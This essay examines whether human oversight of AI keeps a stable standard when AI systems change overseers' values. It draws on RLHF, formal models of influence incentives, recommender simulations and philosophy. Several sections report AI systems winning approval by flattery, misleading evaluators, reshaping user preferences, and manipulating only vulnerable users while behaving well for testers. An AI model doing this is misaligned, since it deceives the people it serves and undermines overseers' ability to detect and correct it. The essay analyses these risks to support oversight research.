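# Whether human oversight of AI keeps a stable standard when AI systems change the overseers' values

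## Why oversight needs a standard the AI system does not set

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. They rate its answers, approve its actions before it takes them, write the rules it should follow, and correct it or switch it off. Developers rely on these judgments to train their systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of any system it classes as high-risk. Oversight assumes that people judge the system by a standard of their own. Over months of use, though, an AI system can affect its overseers through the information it supplies and the habits it encourages, and it may also change what they care about. If it does, their later approval is hard to interpret, because the system may be doing well or the overseers may simply have changed.

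### What overseers do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision up to someone else, or retraining the system. Oversight can happen on the spot, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, or take weeks, as when a developer follows a system's performance over many cases and decides that it needs retraining. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a person may also set the goal beforehand or investigate an incident afterwards.

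AI agents carry out many steps on their own, which makes approval harder. Nobody can approve every step of a long chain, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and how reversible an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Agents ask ordinary users for much of this approval while running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it. "Overseer" therefore covers anyone whose judgments help to train, approve, correct or stop an AI system, including someone who clicks a thumbs-down button.

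Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as comparing what a system does with some benchmark. Many benchmarks exist independently of the overseer, such as whether a brain scan shows a haemorrhage, which a second radiologist can check. But others exist mostly in the overseer's judgment, such as whether a reply to a frightened patient is frank enough.

Her judgments can also become part of the system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can answer questions. Human raters compare its answers and mark which they prefer, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers based on these preferences. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model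 so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Whatever influenced the raters' choices, whether accuracy or just a warm tone, will also influence the finished system. Lambert stresses that RLHF is now only one part of training, and developers also train on problems whose answers a program can verify. Human ratings matter most where no such check exists, which is also where a change in the raters would be hardest to notice.

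A case from 2025 shows how a developer can catch a mistake that comes from relying on user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users who tried it in tests seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. It could recognise the mistake because it also had a written specification that discourages sycophancy and testers whose sense of a good answer differed from the ratings. Such a mistake would be harder to recognise if the values of the testers and the people who write the specification had changed along with those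 of the users.

### A reviewer who changes her mind

In an invented example, a company runs an assistant that answers patients' questions about their test results, and a reviewer rates its replies. Some replies soften bad news by comforting the patient and leaving out poor odds of recovery unless the patient asks. In January the reviewer reads fifty of these and rejects forty-five, because she thinks patients have a right to know their odds. For the next five months she works with the assistant every day. It summarizes cases, drafts her comments and answers her questions about how patients took the news. In June she reads another fifty softened replies and rejects five. The company has not retrained the assistant, so the replies are no different in kind, but her approval rate has risen from 10% to 90%. When the company trains the next version on her June ratings, softening bad news becomes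 the assistant's normal practice.

At least three explanations fit this record. She may have learned that many patients take in the odds better a day later and do ask for them, in which case her June judgment is the better one. Or the assistant may have misled her by writing in its summaries that nearly every patient later asked for the odds and got them, when few did. Or the months of work may have changed her values, so that she still knows what she knew in January, all of it true, but cares less about frankness and now puts comfort first.

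The log of ratings isn't enough to tell which of the three explanations is correct. Asking her doesn't help much either, because under all three she will sincerely report that she sees the matter better now.

Real records have the same gap. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) followed nine people as they graded a language model's attempts to pick out the names mentioned in tweets. Two of them began with the rule that every item had to be a proper noun and marked down any output that broke it. After seeing how the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. The study calls this criteria drift and describes the result as "a dependent, rather than independent assessment of quality". We cannot tell from the grades alone whether the two had found their first rule too strict for the job or had lowered the bar to suit the model. The study compares them to teachers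 who revise a marking scheme as they discover what mistakes students make, which is the charitable reading. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions how far such changes are genuine drift and how far they are a reaction to the particular outputs that evaluators happened to see. Both studies show that a standard can change while people are applying it, but neither shows a change of values, because the grading took minutes and a rule about proper nouns did not involve anyone's deeper commitments.

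Larger datasets don't settle the question either. Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. This is some evidence that experienced users weren't simply inattentive, but they may still have come to mind certain errors less, or those who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

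### Deception, loss of skill and value change

Deception can lead an overseer to approve something bad without changing her standard, because it hides the facts from her. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. RLHF raised human evaluators' approval by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in a programming one, while correctness barely rose. Evaluators also made more mistakes and often felt sure of them. They presumably wanted correct answers throughout, but the models had become better at producing wrong answers that looked right. The researchers could count the errors because they knew which answers were correct, and an evaluator who saw the answer key would probably have withdrawn her approval of the wrong ones.

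An overseer who has lost skill can miss facts that are in plain view. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are worse prepared when it fails. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none, may no longer notice what a contract strategically leaves out. Attention can also fade within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used it to argue for automated checks. The drop is unlikely to mean that the testers had come to favour dangerous commands.

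Mitchell and colleagues add that weakened approvals can lead to even weaker ones. A tired overseer accepts a fluent explanation, developers count the approval as a success, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed outputs, which overseers tend to scrutinise even less. They present this loop as a risk rather than a measured effect. A similar loop could affect the reviewer's values, because her June ratings would train the next assistant that she or her successor works with.

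To test whether the assistant misled her, we can give her the true figures on how many patients asked for their odds and see whether she goes back to rejecting softened replies. To test whether her skill has slipped, we can give her a rest, a smaller pile and some practice at writing replies herself, then see whether she catches omissions she had been passing over. If her judgments change in either test, she is correcting herself by a standard she already holds.

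If the assistant has changed her values, neither remedy helps. She has the true figures and sees the omission, but she still approves because nothing is wrong by her present standard.

But a reviewer who has learned something behaves in the same way. She also knows the facts, notices the omission and approves. Calling her June judgment an improvement under one explanation and a failure under the other requires a standard that comes from neither the assistant nor the June judgment itself.

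In practice, false beliefs and changed values will often occur together. A reviewer who has been reassured by false summaries for months may come to care less about frankness, and may still care less after learning the truth. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single "cognitive state" in its formal model of changing preferences, because all of them affect how a person evaluates what an AI system does. Separating beliefs from values is more useful for repairing oversight, since better information can correct a false belief but may not reverse a change in values.

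### The terms and the central question

A preference is a person's ranking of options at a given time, such as choosing one reply over another today. A value is a lasting commitment about what matters, and it guides many preferences. The reviewer's commitment to frankness is a value. It led her to reject softened replies, and it would also affect her opinion of a doctor who hid a diagnosis. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes a finer distinction among short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These can conflict. For instance, people who plan to wait for a later reward often switch to the immediate one when it becomes available, with no new information and presumably no new values. A changed rating is therefore weak evidence of a changed value, since it may have another cause, such as the reviewer being in a hurry in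 June.

Value drift is any change in a person's or a society's values over time, whatever its cause. Preference shaping is a change in people's preferences caused by a system's actions, intended or not. Neither term implies that the change is bad. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's priorities shift as they age, and that choosing an option can raise a person's opinion of it, mostly when the initial preference was weak. They also point to institutions that deliberately shape what people want and that many people regard as proper, such as moral education and anti-smoking programmes. Few parents would object to an AI tutor that left a pupil fonder of mathematics, though it would be shaping her preferences too.

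Distinguishing acceptable changes in an overseer's values from unacceptable ones requires a reference point, a standard for judging whether the overseer's judgment has gone wrong, and the AI system must not set it. A check is informative only if it could have had a different result. If the system can persuade a reviewer to accept whatever it does, she would have approved regardless of how it behaved. Overseers can still learn from AI systems, even about what matters, as long as the system's influence does not also determine whether that influence is judged to be for the better.

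Formal authority over an AI system does not by itself provide a standard that the system does not set. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that the authority of a system's goal remains traceable to people or institutions, even when they delegate its application. If so, they have the right to revise the standard, but it remains unclear how to judge their revisions after the system has changed their values. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who tells her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, which its developers trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about health instead, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied. The later Alice endorses what the assistant did, though the earlier Alice might have found it horrifying. Both have full authority over Alice's diet,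 so that authority cannot determine which of them to listen to.

The central question is what standard, if any, remains for judging overseers whose values an AI system may have changed, and whether that standard stays stable while the system keeps influencing them. Some appeal to human nature, arguing that people share needs and capacities that limit what an overseer could rightly come to approve and give people common ground for demanding justification from one another. Another option is to use the values people held before they used the system, or the values they would have developed had it done nothing (the no-AI baseline). A third standard is reflective endorsement, meaning what people would approve after informed and careful thought. Others would judge how a value changed, and accept the new value if the process respected the person's own part in forming it. A more radical view is that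 the standard should change with the people who hold it, partly because fixing present values could make later revision unlikely or impossible, a problem called lock-in. The standard could also lie in public norms and institutions that no single overseer can revise alone.

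## How training on human judgments can reward changing the judges

The company in the invented example trains its next assistant on the reviewer's June ratings, although nobody there set out to change her mind about frankness. If training rewards approval, an assistant can gain more of it either by writing replies that meet her standard or by shifting her standard towards the replies it already writes. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the Alice example, built a mathematical model that shows when shifting the standard scores higher.

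### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function represents what people want, and it stays the same throughout.

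Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that it stays the same. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, the mix of beliefs, preferences and emotions mentioned earlier, and writes it θ (theta). A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S, the states of the world outside the person;
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
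- R(s, a, s′; θ), a separate reward function for each θ, which gives the score a person in that cognitive state would assign to the step.

The fourth part lets one action change both the world and the person who judges it. In the reviewer's case, s would include the patient's file and the assistant's draft. She puts frankness first under her January θ and comfort first under her June θ, so the same softened reply scores low on the January reward function and high on the June one. In practice, developers would have to learn these functions from people's feedback. A change in θ may also be only a change in beliefs or mood.

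A policy can be the best one under one θ and a bad one under another. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Even a complete specification of such a model doesn't determine which policy the system ought to follow.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob starts out with ordinary views, and at each step an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Each exposure scores −100 by his original values and +100 by his new ones. The calculations below also use the scores for inaction from another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. In that example, inaction scores +10 per step by the original values and −100 by the new ones.

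Never exposing Bob is the best policy under his original values, even when he has already become a conspiracy theorist, but always exposing him is best under his new values, even when he has recovered. The example therefore leaves it unclear which policy is right.

Developers still need a single total to train on. One candidate is the real-time objective, which scores each step by the values the person holds at that step:

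U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1, where H is the horizon.

This has some appeal, since the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. But Bob still has his original values at the first exposure, so it scores −100, and he has his new values at every later one, so each of those scores 100. A system that always exposes him earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and one that never does earns 10H.

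| Steps | Always expose Bob (real-time total) | Never expose Bob (real-time total) | Always expose Bob, judged throughout by his original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

From three steps onwards, the real-time objective favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This would still be true if the reward for inaction were 0 instead of 10, although the two policies would then tie at two steps. With the reward at 10, exposure wins by 700 points over ten steps, even though it is the worst possible policy by Bob's original values.

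Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already use something close to this objective. These systems count clicks or viewing time as they happen, and a user who clicks on the fiftieth recommendation has already seen the previous forty-nine.

Adding up Bob's scores assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted Bob. On that assumption, a defender of the objective could argue that Bob is perhaps better off after the conversion, since he loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step. But the original Bob could block the conversion by reporting −10,000 for the first exposure, the converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and this could continue indefinitely.

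The result is harder to defend in another of the paper's examples. A person initially gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. Once influenced, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction by five points in either state. Over three steps, constant inaction scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Because she gives higher scores after being influenced, the objective favours a change that she never wants. The same problem would arise if a reviewer became a more generous marker, even if she still ranked every pair of replies as before.

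### Why adding θ to the state does not settle who judges

The problem may seem to come from treating the person separately from the world. We could instead make θ part of the state and use one reward function that depends on θ and the rest of the state. The model would be an ordinary MDP again, and exposure would score −100 when Bob has his original values and +100 when he has his new ones.

Moving θ into the state is mathematically valid, but it only restates the real-time objective, because the person still judges each step by the values they hold at that step. A developer who wanted to judge every step by Bob's original values would write a different reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can reproduce any rule for scoring a whole history of interaction. The MDP stores the full history in the state and awards the entire score at the end. Even with θ in the state,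 someone must first choose the scoring rule.

The example of Diana suggests that we can't make this choice from the numbers alone either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. A nudge energises her, and the energised Diana wants to be nudged even when she is tired. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would side with the energised Diana, and if they are right in both cases, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the right answer in both. Others will side with the tired Diana and call the nudges paternalistic. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently has to appeal to something outside the model, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false.

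Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could include such facts, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice. They also examine objectives based on a person's initial values, the values the person would have had without the system, their final values, or one privileged set of values, and find that each can still reward unwanted influence.

### When changing the person becomes the best policy

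An influence incentive exists when a system can score best only by changing how people evaluate things. To make this precise, Carroll and colleagues compare how θ develops under a given policy with how it would develop if the system did nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the two differ:

P(θ₀, …, θ at the last step | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ at the last step | inaction), for every optimal policy π*.

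If even one of the best-scoring policies leaves the person's development alone, there is no incentive in this sense.

The definition applies even if the system intends nothing and doesn't represent the person. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only random behaviour. If random behaviour changes people's preferences, the objective still creates an influence incentive, because any system that does well on it will change those preferences. Some earlier definitions covered only changes to people that help raise the score, and treated other changes as side effects. Carroll and colleagues include them because they can't assume that side effects are harmless. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also separates incentives from intent, and informally defines an incentive as a behaviour's tendency to increase reward during training.

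This broad definition also covers welcome changes, such as the AI tutor's effect on its pupil. An influence incentive is therefore a reason to examine how a system affects people, but it does not establish whether the effect is bad.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives a condition under which the real-time objective must create an influence incentive. It applies to a simplified setting in which nothing is random and the person has only two possible cognitive states, the original θ₀ and the changed θ₁. A particular action in a particular state moves the person from θ₀ to θ₁, and they can't move back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over the long run. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

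r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε.

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the state just after the change, ε is a positive number, and the maximum is over every policy π₀ that leaves the person unchanged. If the condition holds, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. This means that if the changed person would give a higher average score than the system could ever earn from the unchanged person, changing the person is the best policy when the system is scored over enough steps.

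The proof works because changing someone loses a fixed number of points, while the gains from the change keep accumulating. If the change loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 further steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's example, because he recovers when the exposure stops. If he couldn't recover, the gap would be 100 − 10 = 90 points per step.

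The theorem compares an assistant's score with the best possible score from an unchanged person. This suggests that the incentive to change overseers is strongest where they ask for something difficult and could come to accept something easier. Suppose the June reviewer approves 90% of softened replies. If the January reviewer would approve 95% of well-written frank replies, an assistant that can write them gains nothing by changing her. But if frank replies are so hard to get right that even the best assistant would win her approval for only 70% of them, changing her eventually earns more approval, provided her June values are permanent.

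A system can also change preferences without persuading anyone. Carroll and colleagues adapt Overcooked, a game in which a person and a robot make soup together, so that the player comes to enjoy whichever task they do more. Each onion the player puts in a pot moves their liking for onions halfway to its maximum, from 0 to 0.5 after one onion and to 0.75 after two. A soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who loves onions gets 3 points of enjoyment per soup, while a player who loves deliveries gets 1. A robot trained to maximise the player's real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates, so that a player who prefers deliveries gives up on them, starts carrying onions and ends up happier with the work.

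Theorem 1 describes the best policy in a model and doesn't predict which policy a real training run will produce. A system that never tries the influencing action during training won't be rewarded for it. The model also assumes that we know every cognitive state and how each action affects it, and nobody knows this about a real reviewer. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because even with full knowledge it is still an open question which values should count.

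### Why short horizons do not remove the problem

Theorem 1 concerns long horizons, so shortening them is an obvious remedy, but it only partly works. A myopic objective scores only the next step. If Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist, this keeps the system from showing him conspiracy theories, because the first exposure loses 100 points and the objective doesn't count the later gains. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the objective scores. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, a myopic system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, because the next one scores +100.

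Some kinds of influence also increase a system's reward immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement now, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less engaged later. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user gives ordinary news 2 points and clickbait 3, and gives nothing to whatever follows clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with ordinary news, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 points and clickbait followed by anything earns 3. If it plans again after every item, still looking two steps ahead, it always chooses news. If its scoring ends after the second item, it chooses clickbait for that item because there is no later engagement to lose.

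Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can also reward other strategies, and they suggest that a recommender that stops producing clickbait might begin to encourage addictive use. It is not yet known whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

There may be no safe length in between, either. The paper includes an abstract case in which inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence costs 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. After five steps, inaction leads by 5 points to 4. Influence leads from step six, by 10 to 6, through step fifteen, by 19 to 15. After sixteen steps, inaction leads again, by 16 to 15. A developer who tested this system at five and sixteen steps would find no incentive for influence at either length and could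 wrongly conclude that the lengths in between were safe.

Developers may also find it hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that looks short-sighted because it picks one item at a time, but it chooses each item by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. The developers repeatedly deploy the system, collect new data on session length and retrain the predictor. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. The system's effective horizon is therefore the longest period that its measure of success covers. Similarly, if a company picked its assistant's replies by predicting whether reviewers would still be using the assistant a year later, the company would in effect be training it over a year, even though the assistant writes one reply at a time.

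RLHF, which trains models on human ratings, often scores one reply at a time, so it resembles a myopic objective. It can still reward flattery, since a rater may respond to a compliment before finishing the reply. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, systems trained this way without constraints on their behaviour likely have an incentive to win raters' approval by any means. For a single rating, this usually means influencing the rater's judgment in the moment, since lastingly changing what the rater cares about probably takes longer.

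### What training experiments have shown

Researchers began testing these incentives on simulated users, partly because they can know a simulated user's preferences exactly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a recommender on a small media recommendation problem using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will lead to. The recommender learned to change the simulated users' content preferences and exploit the change to earn more reward.

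In this simulation, users' preferences changed, not just their ratings. But they changed by a rule the researchers had written into the simulated users, modelled on a known cause of opinion shift on social media. The study shows that an ordinary algorithm can find and exploit such a rule without anyone telling it to. It can't show how strongly real people follow the rule, and the simulated problem was much smaller than those real recommenders deal with.

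*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and others at Berkeley, proposed a way to predict such changes before deployment. The researchers used records of past interactions to model how users' preferences develop, then estimated how a new recommendation policy would change those preferences. They also defined a set of policies close enough to a safe one to count as safe. In simulation, recommenders trained to stay within this set avoided making users more predictable and still produced engagement.

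A user with one strong interest is easier to serve than a user with many weak ones, so training can reward a recommender for making users more predictable, whatever they come to like. The study's method for estimating changes in preferences has to infer those preferences from behaviour, using an assumed mathematical link between the two. If that link is wrong, the estimates will be too. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, said the study revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users' preferences, beliefs and mood. That wording suggests intent, which the experiments did not test, and could be mistaken for a finding about real users, although the experiments used simulated ones.

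Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from recommenders to language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, in settings that resembled real chatbot use. The models reliably learned extreme ways to game the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

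This targeting makes the behaviour hard to notice. If 2% of users were vulnerable and a developer checked the conversations of fifty users chosen at random, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none of the fifty was vulnerable. Average ratings would also look good, because the manipulated users are satisfied too. Williams and Carroll warn that further safety training and using a second language model to filter out bad replies may seem more promising than they are.

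This experiment shows that manipulative replies can earn higher ratings, but not that they change values, because its simulated users have no lasting commitments for a reply to alter. The earlier evidence from real people doesn't show a change in values either, since neither the study of misleading answers after RLHF nor OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update measured it.

The simulations date from 2021 to 2024 and used systems much weaker than current ones. They are good evidence that the mechanism in the formal model can arise in training, but not of how strong it is today. A more capable assistant might gain less from changing a demanding reviewer because it could meet her standard honestly, but it might also be better at changing her.

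The targeting result also suggests that testing could miss such problems. If a model learned to manipulate only susceptible users and to behave well with expert testers, such as those who had doubts about the GPT-4o update, the testers would have nothing unusual to report.

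## Human nature as a common standard and a basis for mutual accountability

A company can't work out whose judgment to trust by adding more testers if an AI system can influence the new testers too. Human nature has long been proposed as a standard that changes much more slowly than testers do.

The case for using human nature as a standard starts from what nearly all people have in common. They fall ill and die, depend on others for years as children, suffer when others deceive or abandon them, and can ask one another for reasons. These traits didn't come from an AI system, and five months with an assistant won't remove them. If the reviewer began to approve replies that left patients unable to choose a treatment, a critic could object that seriously ill people need to be able to plan. This would be true whatever the reviewer had preferred in January or June. The patient and the developer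 share this need, so each can appeal to it against the other. A shared nature might also distinguish the two cases to which Carroll and colleagues gave identical numbers. Exercise is good for a human body like Diana's, while conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, which make it harder for anyone to get what they need.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defended a biological version of this view in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of our species that come from genes rather than environment, and he argued that human rights rest on it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984) that our growing technological power gives us a duty to act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life. Both were concerned with threats to humanity as a whole, so their standards are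 coarse. We could use them to condemn a technology that left people unable to care for their children, but they are little help in judging softened replies, because people typically dread bad news and also typically want to know where they stand.

### Lewis on people who design consciences

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, thought biology could not supply the standard. *The Abolition of Man* (1943), his three lectures on education, begins with a school textbook which taught that someone who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing their own feelings. Lewis held the older view that a feeling can fit or fail to fit its object. He used the Chinese word Tao, "the Way", for the objective order of values that our feelings should fit. In an appendix he collected similar precepts from Egyptian, Babylonian, Hindu, Chinese, Norse and other sources, though he denied that agreement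 among traditions could prove them valid.

In *C. S. Lewis*, a summary of the lectures, Arend Smilde explains why Lewis rejected instinct as a foundation. Having an urge doesn't show that we ought to follow it. Urges also conflict, and any wish to secure humanity's distant future is much weaker than the wish to save one's own life or one's children. People therefore need something other than instinct to decide which urge to obey. The same reasoning counts against Fukuyama's version unless he adds a principle for deciding which typical human traits matter.

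The last lecture is about people who could design other people's consciences. Lewis argues that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Whoever controls the aeroplanes can transport other people or bomb them, and each generation shapes the world the next one lives in. He imagines a generation that can use the science of heredity and education to give its descendants whatever values it likes, and he calls the few who choose those values the Conditioners.

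Parents and teachers have always tried to shape values, but they had little power to do so, and they were themselves bound by the values they taught. A Roman father who believes it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and teaches his son to believe it, passes on a value that binds them both. If he teaches it only because he finds the boy's belief useful, he is, in Lewis's comparison, like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

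The Conditioners have no such values to answer to. They can't consult duty when deciding whether future people will have a sense of duty and what it will require, because, as Lewis writes, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." They can't appeal to goodness either, because they are choosing what others will call good. He concludes that they will act on whichever impulse is strongest, and that everyone they design will live with the results. In his view, only an objective standard can bind both rulers and ruled.

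The reviewer's June ratings are a small example of this difficulty. But Lewis's Conditioners know what they are doing, whereas nobody at the company chose her new values. Training that rewards approval could change reviewers and developers together, and there might be no Conditioner at all. Lewis did not consider this case. He allowed that the Conditioners might keep some of their old conscience for a while, but we can't expect a reward function to have one.

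His standard can develop. He compares morality to a language. A poet who loves the language can change it from within, while a theorist who redesigns it for convenience can damage it. A legitimate reformer shows that a precept conflicts with a deeper one that its defenders also accept. The reviewer could pass this test by arguing that frankness was always meant to help patients decide, and that a frightened patient can't take in a number. Her case would be weaker if she could say only that comfort now seems more important to her.

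But a capable assistant could probably supply an argument of the right form for either conclusion. Lewis also thought that only people with a good moral upbringing could tell which changes were in the spirit of the tradition. If months of using the assistant have altered the reviewer's moral feelings, she may no longer be able to tell. In that case, the moral order would still be as stable as Lewis believed, but overseers would have lost access to it.

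Catholic teaching is a prominent current version of the view that people receive their moral nature rather than make it. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, holds that all people have dignity because they are created in the image of God, whatever their skills, and that human beings, unlike machines, are moral agents. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) sets out a Christian understanding of the human being in response to transhumanism and posthumanism, which look to technology to improve human beings or take them beyond their present form. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

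By this teaching, an overseer who came to measure people's worth by their usefulness would be wrong, however sincerely she held the new view. Someone who doesn't believe in God has less reason to accept its foundation. Lewis tried to avoid this problem by saying that his lectures were not an argument for theism, but his readers must still accept that values are objective.

### Carlsmith's answer to Lewis

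In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that some of the people who work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems suitable goals, resemble the Conditioners. They expect technology to let a small group steer the values of the future, and they doubt that any objective morality could guide the group. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but thinks Lewis's argument fails.

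One fault in Lewis's argument is that the bad consequences of having no objective order are not evidence that one exists. Another is that the argument applies too widely. If shaping someone's values is tyranny unless an objective order authorises it, then without such an order the Roman father is a tyrant whatever he teaches, and so are ordinary teachers, friends and artists.

Carlsmith's main answer is that people who regard values as part of nature still have values. Suppose we could make ourselves love cruelty instead of joy. We could refuse because we would then create a cruel world, which we don't want. Lewis would object that we are using our love of joy to judge whether to keep that same love. Carlsmith agrees that we are, and sees no confusion in it.

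People without Lewis's beliefs can also refuse to brainwash. Carlsmith distinguishes creating a person who will love joy from breaking into a sleeping woman's house and altering her brain so that she does. The alteration goes against values the sleeper already has. With people who already exist, he relies on familiar norms about consent, understanding and the freedom to walk away. He would let someone try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his neurons. He argues that forcing people's minds into agreement would be unacceptable even if the values were objectively true. But he thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children.

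This is a good reply to Lewis's claim that the Conditioners would have no motive left but impulse. A developer who doesn't believe in the Tao can still decline to build an assistant that wears down its reviewers' standards, simply because she cares about the reviewers. But this works because she still holds the values at stake. In June the reviewer puts comfort first. If we offered to restore her January values, she could refuse by the same reasoning, since she would expect them to make her treat patients in a way she now finds harsh. Carlsmith shows how people can protect the values they have, but not whether they should recover values they have lost. He also assumes a moment of choice, which the reviewer may never have had.

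Carlsmith himself sees a problem with influencing people only in ways they would endorse. A young child has no settled outlook to consult, and he thinks adults are partly unformed too. There may be no fact about what the January reviewer would have said in cases she had never considered. So even among people who all refuse to brainwash, it remains an open question what makes a change of values legitimate.

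### Habermas on authorship and equality

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to find a standard in human nature without relying on an objective moral order or a list of traits people ought to have. His book *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, is mainly about parents who might choose their children's genes. Habermas called it an attempt to clarify some confused intuitions and doubted that he had succeeded even halfway.

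Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, explains that by human nature he means what we find in ourselves without having chosen it, which came about by chance and lay beyond anyone's control. He wants to protect the way people come by their traits, whatever those traits are. The argument has five steps:

1. People can take part in morality as equals only if they can see themselves as the authors of their own lives.
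2. They can see themselves this way partly because no other person designed them.
3. Parents who choose a child's genes to suit their own preferences put an intention where chance used to be, and the child may grow up burdened by what they expected.
4. Parents also shape children by raising them, but a grown child can criticise an upbringing and reject parts of it. The child can't argue with a choice of genes or undo it.
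5. The parents have therefore decided something about the child that the child can neither answer nor decide about them. The two may no longer be able to face each other as equals who can each call the other to account.

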